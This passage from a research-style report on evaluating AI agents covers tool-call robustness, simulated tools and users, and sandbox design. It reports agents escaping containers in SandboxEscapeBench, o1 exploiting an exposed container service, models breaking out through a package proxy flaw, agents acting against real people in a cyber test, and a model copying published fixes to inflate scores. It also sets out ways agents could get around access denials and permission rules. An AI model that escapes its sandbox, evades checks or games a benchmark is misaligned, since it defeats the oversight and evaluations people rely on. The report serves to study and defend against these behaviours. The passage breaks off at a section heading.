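| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Most of the additional errors come from parameter values left in the user's language, such as a city's name in Chinese characters. Luo and colleagues checked this explanation by translating the requests but leaving the parameter values in English. Errors fell sharply, and GPT-5 and Llama sometimes did as well as they had in English, or better.

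All five models did better in Igbo than in Chinese, despite having seen much less Igbo in training, because they copied Igbo words into the parameters less often. A larger share of their Igbo errors came from misunderstanding the request, which could be more dangerous. A tool that receives Chinese characters where it expects English will often return an error, but a misunderstood request can produce a valid call that does the wrong thing.

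A value in the wrong language can also do harm without causing an error. Suppose an employee asks an agent in Chinese to delete old customer records except those with the status "legal hold". If the agent writes the status in Chinese, the database finds no records with that status and deletes the protected ones too. A test that checks only whether the call ran would miss this mistake.

Luo and colleagues count a value as wrong unless it matches the expected text, so a tool that accepts several spellings of a city would fail less often. Under this strict matching, even paraphrasing the English requests raised the error rate substantially. Translating the request or the call, or telling the model which language to use, reduced the errors, but none of these fixes made the models perform as well as they did in English.

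Two other benchmarks, *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) and *BabelArena* (2026), also treat these untranslated values as a separate type of error. Separating them helps a team because the remedy is to convert the values before the call rather than to improve the agent's choice of tool.

The language of tool descriptions also affects performance. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed 68% of tasks on the first attempt when all tool descriptions were in English, and 55% when the descriptions were in a mix of five languages. Most of the drop came with the first additional language, so a company that connects even one tool with Thai documentation should test again.

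### Runtime errors, and training on disturbed examples

Zhou and colleagues simulate a failing tool by intercepting the agent's first call and returning an error message instead of a result. The agent then gets one more turn and earns credit only if it makes the correct call.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a model more robust with domain randomisation, a method from robotics. Engineers randomly vary friction, textures and other properties of a simulator during training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range the robot has practised on. The researchers applied the method to ToolRL, a public recipe that trains a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning. For each task, the model writes four candidate answers. A program awards up to one point for the format and up to three for the right tool and parameters, and training makes the higher-scoring answers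 more likely. The researchers changed only the training data, replacing the recipe's 4,000 clean examples with a similar number of disturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 disturbances that need no live tool. The new examples contained typos, duplicate tools and misleading names, but no runtime errors.

The model still recovered from runtime errors more often. Its accuracy fell by 23.1 points after an error, about 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for the model trained on clean examples. The paper's explanation is that practice with confusing inputs made the model more persistent. The table shows the share of correct calls after each error for o4-mini and three versions of the 3-billion-parameter model.

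| Reply to the first call | o4-mini | 3B model, before tool training | 3B, trained on clean examples | 3B, trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 70.9% | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Unreadable response | 66.8% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Timeout | 62.3% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Server error | 61.3% | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unexpected response format | 52.3% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
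| Credentials rejected | 9.5% | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Too many requests | 7.0% | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |

The 27% is less impressive when compared with the original model. Before any tool training, the model lost 23.7 points after an error, almost the same as after training on disturbed examples. Training on disturbed examples therefore avoided the wider gap that training on clean ones produced. This is still useful to anyone who trains agents, particularly since a version that learned by imitating clean examples recovered in fewer than 4% of cases. But it is weaker evidence that the method teaches a model to handle errors it has never seen. Each version also comes from a single training run.

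Persistence can also lead to more wrong calls. Across the six kinds of error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, 380 of them by making no call and 428 by making a wrong one. After training on disturbed examples, it failed 702 times, with about 240 missing calls and 462 wrong ones. The 13% drop in total failures improves accuracy, but the change could make the model either more or less safe, because a missing call usually changes nothing, while a wrong call may change something it shouldn't.

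Most of o4-mini's loss came from two of the six errors, rejected credentials and too many requests. On the other four it lost only about 10 points on average. Repeating a call with credentials that the service has just reported as invalid or expired is usually pointless, and after a message about too many requests it makes sense to wait. An agent that stopped and told the user about the expired password would score zero. The 30-point figure therefore partly measures how often models don't retry when retrying would be of little use.

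Every disturbed run received its fault, so the 30-point loss applies only when an error occurs. If 1% of tool calls fail in production, the average loss on a task with one call is about 0.3 points. A task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one failure, so errors matter much more in long tasks. Errors can also persist. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout on up to three retries, the clean-trained model's share of correct calls fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

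Apart from o4-mini, the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models. Within that range, larger models did not reliably do better. For example, the 32-billion version of LoopTool lost 39.6 points after errors, while the 8-billion version lost 29.6.

Other work suggests that tool outputs are a weak point more generally. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered requests, tool interfaces, tool outputs and the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases with seven models, and altering tool outputs caused the most trouble. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which uses longer tasks, most models succeeded less often in runs with more tool errors, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. Harder tasks might cause both the errors and the failures, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 recovers badly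 from errors.

### When a retry pays twice

Suppose an accounting agent has to pay a supplier $4,800. It calls the payment tool and the bank transfers the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees a timeout error. It would see the same error if the connection had dropped before the order reached the bank. Retrying would be correct in that case, but here it would pay the supplier twice. Giving up isn't safe either, since an employee who hears that the payment failed may make it again by hand.

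The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it should look up whether the payment exists and pay only if it doesn't. In *AgentRobustBench*, this look-up would score zero and an immediate retry would earn full credit, because the scoring program checks for the original call. The retry is harmless there because the intercepted call never ran. A test for double payments needs a mock tool that records the payment first and then reports a timeout, so that the tester can count the payments at the end.

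A look-up can also fail by returning an old copy of the data. Zhou and colleagues list this fault among those they left for later versions. If the bank's list of payments is a minute out of date, the agent doesn't find the earlier payment and pays again.

Idempotency is a more dependable protection. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but transferring $4,800 or deleting the oldest 10,000 records is not. Deleting all records created before a fixed date is idempotent, as long as nobody adds more old records between attempts.

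A payment service can make transfers idempotent with a key:

1. Before the first call, the scaffold creates a unique key for this payment and sends it with the order.
2. The bank makes the transfer and stores the key with the result.
3. If another order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.

The key has to stay the same across retries, which is harder with an agent than with ordinary software. If the model generates a new key for each call, the bank treats the retry as a new payment. Computing the key from the call's parameters doesn't solve this, because models don't always repeat a call exactly. When the clean-trained model made a wrong call after an error, it typically used the same tool with slightly different values. An agent that changed the payment note from "Invoice 731" to "Invoice 731, second attempt" would get a new key and pay twice.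 A safer scaffold would tie the key to the invoice and require a person's approval for any second payment on it.

### From wrong calls to harmful ones

The benchmarks by Zhou, Luo and Zheng and their colleagues measure whether a call is correct, but a wrong call is not necessarily harmful. Asking for the weather in the wrong city may do no harm, whereas paying the wrong supplier loses money. Accuracy can also hide which error occurred. Soni (2026) points out in *ToolFailBench* that a model that never calls a necessary tool can get the same final score as one that calls it and ignores the result. When paying a bill, the first model would leave it unpaid, while the second might ignore the confirmation and pay again.

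*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) cites SafeToolBench and ToolSword, which were both built to study the safety of tool use directly. A safety benchmark's harm rate is useful for this question only if its tools also fail, deny access or have their descriptions changed during the test.

What an agent does after being denied access deserves the most attention. Repeating a call with rejected credentials mostly wastes time, but an agent could also search the file system for another password, use a colleague's account or find a route that skips the check. *AgentRobustBench* can't detect any of this, because it ends after one more turn and counts every call except the expected one as equally wrong. More persistent agents might be more likely to try these workarounds, although the training experiment provides no evidence either way. OpenAI's July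 incident is a reason to find out, because most of the trouble seems to have begun with tasks the agents couldn't solve. Testers should therefore let the run continue after denying access, and record separately whether the agent stopped, asked for help, repeated the call or tried to get in another way.

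## How closely do simulated tools and users match real ones?

An agent that is denied access to a service can try another way in only if the test environment contains one. A team can build that environment from responses written by a language model, coded mock tools, local copies of real software or live services, and this choice determines which behaviour can appear in the test.

Suppose an agent sends an email. A language model simulating the mail tool returns something like "Email sent". A coded mock tool adds the message to a list and returns a message number. A local mail server puts the message in a test inbox, or rejects it if the address is malformed. A live service delivers it to a person.

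| Environment | What it reproduces | What it misses | Harm a test can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses written by a language model | Plausible replies from almost any tool, without new code | Actual data and side effects | None directly, since no tool runs |
| Coded mock tools | Consistent, repeatable changes to invented data | Faults, side effects and routes that nobody coded | None, if the mock has no link to the real service |
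| Local copies of real software | Real commands, logins, error messages and side effects | Live data, outside services and real users | Damage to the copy, or to other systems if the isolation fails |
| Live services | Current behaviour of the real system | Exact repeatability | Real messages, payments and deletions |

Most published tests do not use live services. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 34 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks as sandboxed, a category that includes mock tools. Of the other six, four run real tools in containers, one simulates its tools with a language model, and one uses live systems.

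### Tools played by a language model

Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulated 311 tools across 144 test cases. According to Li, Fung and colleagues, an evaluation took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic and rejected the other 31.2%. The survey calls that 31.2% a false positive rate, but a false positive rate is the share of safe runs wrongly reported as failures. Neither figure measures how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

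*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) contains a typical prompt for a language model that simulates tools, though here the simulator is used to train agents, not to test their safety. The prompt includes the conversation so far, the list of tools and the agent's latest call. The model first checks that the call is readable and the tool exists, then writes a realistic result or an error, such as one about a missing recipient. It also grades how well the call serves the user. Because the same model does both, a single mistake can lead it to report that a harmful call worked as intended and to reward the call.

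A language model generates these replies without running a database. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which also simulates tools with a language model, uses a judge to compare the simulated replies with real ones for format, error messages and consistency with earlier results. According to the judge's instructions, the simulator can't see the real environment's state. It can learn what a list of files usually looks like, but not which files are on a particular computer. If the database agent from earlier sections deleted old customers in such a simulation, their invoices would disappear only if the model left them out of later replies.

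ToolEmu also deliberately makes trouble more likely. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that its requests omit details the agent needs and its emulator creates difficult situations. This helps find failures, but it also exposes agents to more risky situations, so the 23.9% is not a forecast for production. *Check Yourself* ran ToolEmu on newer agents, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Qwen3-32B as both emulator and judge. Comparing its scores with the original ones would mix the effects of better agents and a different environment.

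### Coded tools, and how MCP-Persona checked them

A mock tool written in code keeps its own records, so a deleted customer stays deleted. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), each scenario lists tools for looking things up, for safe actions, and for actions that cross a boundary or have serious consequences. The tools change data in memory and never touch a real service, command line or password. Because the forbidden action is on the list, the test shows whether an agent takes an available shortcut, but not whether it would have found one by itself.

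Mock tools can also be wrong about the service they imitate, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, measured how wrong. Their benchmark covers personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, an office suite with chat and calendars. Tests on people's own accounts would expose private data, so the researchers built simulated versions in four steps:

1. They connected the real tools to test accounts and recorded the responses to valid calls.
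2. A language model altered those calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory values.
3. They sent the altered calls to the live service and recorded the errors.
4. A language model wrote a program for each tool that reproduces the recorded behaviour and saves changes to the user's data.

They then compared the simulated versions of all 14 Lark tools with 50 real interaction traces, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each comparison, they worked out the real service's starting data and loaded it into the simulator. Without this step, the simulator might reject a call only because its data lacked the right user, which would look like a fault in the program. They ran the same comparison on tools simulated from the documentation alone.

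| Measure | Simulated from recorded behaviour | Simulated from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly succeeded or failed | 47 of 50 (94%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Rejected a call that really succeeded | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Accepted a call that really failed | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| F1 score for successful calls | 93.8% | 53.3% |
| Similarity of wording (METEOR, 0 to 1) | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Half the calls succeeded and half failed, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and 29 out of 50 is not clearly better. Documentation often omits limits and error conditions, so a simulator built from it has to guess them. The eight wrongly accepted calls matter most for safety, because an agent would miss the information that a real refusal would have given it.

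Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in wording to generic error messages, which replaced the real service's specific codes. An agent uses the error to decide what to do next. In one of their tasks, the agent has to schedule a meeting hosted by a colleague. It has only her phone number, but the calendar tool requires her Lark user ID. Weaker agents put the phone number in the ID field. An error that names this field would suggest looking up the ID, whereas "request failed" could lead an agent to repeat the call or invent an ID. If the real service returns "permission denied" but the simulator returns "file not found", an agent might create a new file, and the tester would not find out whether it respects a refusal.

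The 94% match rate is good, but with 50 traces, its 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 98%. If each response had an independent 94% chance of matching, all ten responses in a ten-call task would match only 54% of the time. The check covers one of the benchmark's 12 personal applications. Because the researchers rebuilt the starting data, the check can't show whether the benchmark's invented data resemble a real account.

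### Local copies of real software

Real programs produce their own errors and side effects, so test designers don't have to predict them. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives agents a Linux container with local web, mail and name services, but imitates business services and external tools. According to the paper, this setup can reveal partly completed tasks and failures to recover from errors, which fixed responses miss.

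*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in containers with a command line, file system, browser and Python interpreter. The containers also held working copies of GitLab, which stores code, and two other office websites. Language models played colleagues and customers, some with harmful aims. In one of the 356 tasks, a script deletes data, and the agent learns this beforehand only if it opens the file. With a mock "run script" tool, the agent would have nothing to inspect.

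The researchers published the first results in July 2025 and later added GPT-5. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each run reached the risky situation and whether the agent then acted unsafely. The last column of the table combines the other two to give the share of all runs in which the agent acted unsafely.

| Model | Unsafe, among runs that reached the risk | Never reached the risk | Unsafe, among all runs |
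|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 39.7% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 40.3% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 48.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 43.3% | 41.2% |

Both DeepSeek models were more likely than GPT-5 to act unsafely once they reached the risk, but they acted unsafely in a smaller share of all runs because they more often got stuck on a login page or a tool call before reaching it. Better models will probably get stuck less often, so their total harm could rise even if they handle each risk as well as these models do. All seven models are older than the leading ones of 2026.

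The judge also missed many unsafe runs. In a sample of GPT-4o runs, human reviewers rated 71.7% unsafe, while the judge rated only 35.9% unsafe, partly because it treated error messages as evidence that the agent had not reached the risky step. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table. Using working software partly solves this problem, because a script can check whether a file is gone or a document is public. In about 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the judge rated the run safe although a script had found damage.

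Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, used working websites, an Android emulator and two robot simulators. None of their 1,312 tasks involves a malicious user. They published results for 13 agents in March 2026:

- On websites, they tested GPT-5 and AWM, an agent that reuses workflows from past tasks.
- On Android, they tested GPT-4-1106-Preview, GPT-5 and AutoGLM.
- For planning a household robot's actions, they tested GPT-5, two versions of Qwen3-VL-30B, InternVL3.5-30B and RoboBrain2.0-32B.
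- For controlling a robot arm, they tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

OpenVLA-OFT had the best result, completing 35.19% of its tasks safely. GPT-5, acting as a household planner, completed 65.8% of tasks, but most of those runs (41.0% of the total) were unsafe.

Unlike OpenAgentSafety, BeSafe-Bench counts a run as safe even if the agent never encountered the risk. On Android, GPT-4-1106-Preview had a safety rate of 79.2% and GPT-5 had 68.0%. But in 60.0% of GPT-4-1106-Preview's runs, the agent failed the task and was counted as safe. When they completed the task, both models were safe about 72% of the time. Li, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that failures inflated the Android safety rates. On websites, though, 60% of GPT-5's runs both failed and did something unsafe.

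These results complicate a claim by Li, Fung and colleagues that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behaviour. Realistic software can expose more harm, but it can also stop a weak agent before the agent does any. Their survey's benchmarks also differ in tasks, models and scoring, and only five use containers or live systems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of realism.

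Testing on live services avoids the remaining differences in software, but the tester can't restore them to an earlier state, and an update may change the result between two runs. Test accounts like those used in MCP-Persona protect users' data but usually lack the years of messages and contacts in a real account. If the agent sends an email from a test account to the wrong address, it still reaches a stranger.

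### Simulated customers

Even a perfect copy of the software doesn't reproduce the people who use it. Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench to measure the gap between simulated and real users. In this benchmark, an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, and a language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. The agent succeeds if it makes the expected changes to the database and gives the customer any required information.

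*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, who played the customers across all 165 tasks. In the main comparison, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or people, which the researchers attribute to the models following instructions poorly rather than to realism.

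The simulators were easier customers. They gave all their details at once and rarely got angry. GPT-4o, for example, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A similarity score from 0 to 100 combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

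Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can make an agent look either worse or better than it is with real people. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer moved success on the shop tasks from 67.0% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 75.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). They then gave 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, choosing tasks at six levels of difficulty based on five runs with a simulated customer. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

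Chance probably explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, and would then look harder than it is. The drop from 60% to 39% is more difficult to attribute to chance, although each level contains only three tasks.

Using a single simulated customer also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between the four countries were not significant.

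Neither study measured harm, and a more cooperative customer does not necessarily make an agent safer. The finding most relevant to safety comes from Seshadri and colleagues, whose agent took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group. An unnecessary action could be a refund or a cancelled order. The customer was at fault in 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 with simulators. Some of this may come from role-playing, since participants had to follow instructions about an invented order, whereas real customers know what they bought.

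The success measure is doubtful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and considered a third of the officially successful ones partly successful at best. Having a language model rate the conversations doesn't solve this, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did.

When the researchers instructed a GPT-5-mini simulator to act more like a person on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more realistic, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

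### Realistic enough for which behaviour?

An environment can be realistic enough to test one behaviour but not another. Suppose a company wants to test whether its support agent would email a password to a customer. The tester can put a unique fake password in the agent's files, connect a mock mail server that accepts every message, and search the outgoing mail for the password. The server doesn't have to deliver the email, because the leak is complete once the agent sends it. This test would miss a password that the agent posted on a shared page, so the tester needs a mock for every route through which the password could leak.

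The same mail server can't test how the agent handles an angry customer, because it never replies. The agent might correctly refuse a refund in its first message but give in after the fourth complaint, and the test would end after the first message. A simulated customer who politely accepts the refusal would also miss this failure. The tester needs a simulated customer who keeps pushing, though the mail software can stay as crude as before. The tester should also compare the simulated complaints with real ones, particularly in how often customers persist after a refusal.

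In a test of destructive commands, the files and the links between them have to be real enough for a mistake to spread, but the user can be a script with one fixed request. A test of what an agent does after a service denies it access needs the service's exact error message and a forbidden route that works, such as a colleague's password in a readable file. Without that route, an agent that looked for a way around the denial and found none could end the run in the same state as an agent that stopped when it was denied access.

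## What does a sandbox prevent, and how does it change the test?

A tester who leaves a forbidden route open has to make sure that it leads to nothing real. The sandbox is meant to ensure this. It usually combines several layers, and one of them can fail or be missing while the others work.

| Layer | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Where the agent's code runs | Damage inside that space |
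| Resources | Processor time, memory, disk space and length of the run | Harm that is quick and cheap |
| Files | What the code can read and change | Misuse of files the agent needs |
| Network | Which addresses the code can contact | Misuse of services the agent may contact |
| Credentials | Which accounts the agent can use | Anything those accounts can do |
| Permitted actions | Which tool calls run, fail or wait for approval | Harm from calls that a rule or a person allows |
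| Logging | Nothing, but it records what the agent did | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |

The layers have to be out of the agent's reach. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training sandbox in which agents have full administrator rights, but the network rules, the correct answers and the log of tool calls are kept outside it. A check that runs inside the sandbox is weaker, because an agent could replace the program that lists files with one that hides the agent's changes.

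### Containers and virtual machines

A container has its own files and processes but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the computer it runs on, called the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A flaw in the shared kernel may let code escape from a container, while code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Many open-source agents and developer tools still use ordinary containers, which are faster and work with more software.

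A configuration mistake can defeat either kind of isolation. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 found a container-management service that the testers had left exposed and used it to read protected files.

### Telling an agent not to use the network, and blocking it

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) distinguishes inner protections, which rely on the agent's behaviour, from outer protections, which are technical limits on the environment. A prompt instruction such as "do not use the network" is an inner protection. The paper criticises security benchmarks for relying almost entirely on inner protections while testing whether agents can think like attackers.

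Permission rules are stricter than instructions but can still miss forbidden actions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the software checks a command's text before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. Suppose a rule forbids the usual download command, but the agent runs the project's test script, which downloads a file. The command's text mentions only the tests, so the rule doesn't block it. A sandbox that blocks network access would stop the download regardless of which command started it.

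The choice also affects what a test can measure. A tester who leaves the network open and tells the agent not to use it learns whether the agent obeys. If the network is blocked and the agent has no such instruction, an agent that tries to connect may innocently be trying to install a package. To measure obedience safely, a tester can give the instruction, block the network, and log every attempt to connect.

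### How an allowed service extends an agent's reach

Few useful agents can work without network access, so sandboxes usually allow some services, such as a software package registry. The agent can then do anything those services make possible. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the test environment gave no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied packages (*Benchmark Contamination*, 2026).

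An agent can use an allowed service to act outside its sandbox without exploiting any flaw. Claude Code's network proxy checks the name of the site but by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If a company allows a code-hosting site so that the agent can download libraries, the proxy can't distinguish a download from an upload of the company's own code. The network rule alone wouldn't prevent such uploads, though withholding credentials for the site would prevent some of them.

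A narrower service reduces this risk. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches a stored index of web results that OpenAI maintains, so it can read about a library without connecting to the library's website. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that users should still treat these results as untrusted, because a stored page can also contain malicious instructions.

### Can agents break out of a container?

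*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 scenarios. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In each scenario, the agent has a command line inside a container with a known weakness and succeeds if it reads a secret text stored outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so an agent that gets out is still isolated from real systems.

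The sandbox weaknesses range from common configuration mistakes to kernel flaws, and experts rated how hard they are to exploit from 1 to 5. Each model had five attempts per scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The largest models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, where an escape would take a security professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of attempts. No model escaped at level 4 or 5.

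These results were soon out of date. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. They compare this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which exaggerates the improvement. The 56% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of five attempts succeeded. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens.

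The number of failures gives a fairer figure. The success rates below assume that each model made all 90 planned attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The crashes happened because the agents broke their own sandboxes while trying to escape. Mythos Preview never failed in any other way, so the 84% figure may understate its ability. Safety testers often discard crashed runs as technical errors. Doing so here would have removed only runs in which the agent was attacking its sandbox.

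The researchers told the agents to escape, put a weakness in every container and had nobody watching for attacks, so these figures don't estimate the chance that an agent will escape in production. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that SandboxEscapeBench measures how well agents exploit an existing weakness, not how many weaknesses a sandbox has. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the first round used a publicly known weakness, so a well-configured and fully patched container should hold up better than these results suggest.

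It is hard to be sure that a container is well configured, though. While building the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine. A product team will probably leave similar gaps, since specialists in sandbox security did. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating a plain container as insufficient by default.

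Low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped calling tools before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and wrote something that looked like a refusal in about 46% of its runs. Part of the drop may therefore be due to refusal, which a different prompt might remove.

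### Processor and memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how computing resources affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended processor and memory limits. Engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. These ranged from stopping a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended limits to having no cap at all.

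Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Scores barely changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory began to make new approaches possible. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits. In one task, some models first install a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any code, while others solve the problem with the standard library.

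The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run 10 times.

Chance can produce differences of a similar size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Repeating the test averages out this variation but does not remove the effect of a memory limit, which applies to every run.

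These studies measured ability, so they don't show how memory limits affect harm. Tight limits could plausibly give the agent fewer chances to do harm during the test. If the database agent tries to load the whole customer table and the system stops its container, the tester never sees which records it would have deleted. Leaving out tasks could have the same effect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. A safety test that dropped its most technically demanding tasks might drop the ones that give the agent the most access.

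### What a closed network hides

Cutting off the internet can change scores far more than memory does. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, which uses bugs that public projects have since fixed. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and blocked internet access except to package registries, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*).

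With open access, Opus 4.8 often copied the published fix. A second model read 731 of its runs and classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving the answer. These made up about 55% of all tasks, but the score fell by only 14.1 points once Opus 4.8 could no longer access the answers, so it could probably have fixed most of those bugs without looking them up. The restrictions also removed legitimate help such as online documentation, so copying does not account for the whole drop. However, the small loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that documentation mattered little for that model.

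The closed network made the score a better measure of coding ability, but it also hid a habit that could matter in production. Opening the network would reveal the habit, at the risk of letting an agent do real harm. AISI ran some of its cyber tests with open internet access to see what the models could do, and in July 2026 it discovered that agents in one of these tests had acted against real people and organisations. A safer compromise is to put a copy of the forbidden material on a local server and log which agents read it.

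### Short runs, fake credentials and resets

Anthropic notes that time limits affect scores in some configurations but gives no figure. The closest available measurement is of token budgets, in SandboxEscapeBench. Across all the scenarios, success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, so a test that stops early can miss an ability that a longer run would reveal. Most successful escapes took fewer than 25 messages, but more than 10% of those by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. At about two messages per step, a 30-step limit like the one in the database agent's test would have stopped these longer runs before they succeeded.

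Fake credentials can also end a test too soon. If the agent finds a fake password and tries it, the service rejects it, and the tester learns that the agent was willing to use it but not what it would have done once inside. With a working password for a mock account, the tester could learn both. Claude Code can give the agent's commands a placeholder instead of a real access token, and its proxy substitutes the real token when a request goes to an approved site. The agent never holds the token, so it can't leak it, but it can still do anything on that site that the token permits. With a token for a test account, a tester could use this feature to watch what the agent does with its access without risking a real secret.

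Testers usually restore the environment after each run, which keeps runs independent but hides harm that builds up over several sessions. For example, Anthropic warns that if a Claude Code user turns off the file restrictions and lets commands run without approval, a command can change files that later commands rely on and so widen its own access the next time. A test that restores every file after each session would erase the change before it had any effect. To catch this, the tester has to compare the files before and after each run, or let some environments persist across sessions.

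### Sandboxes in coding products

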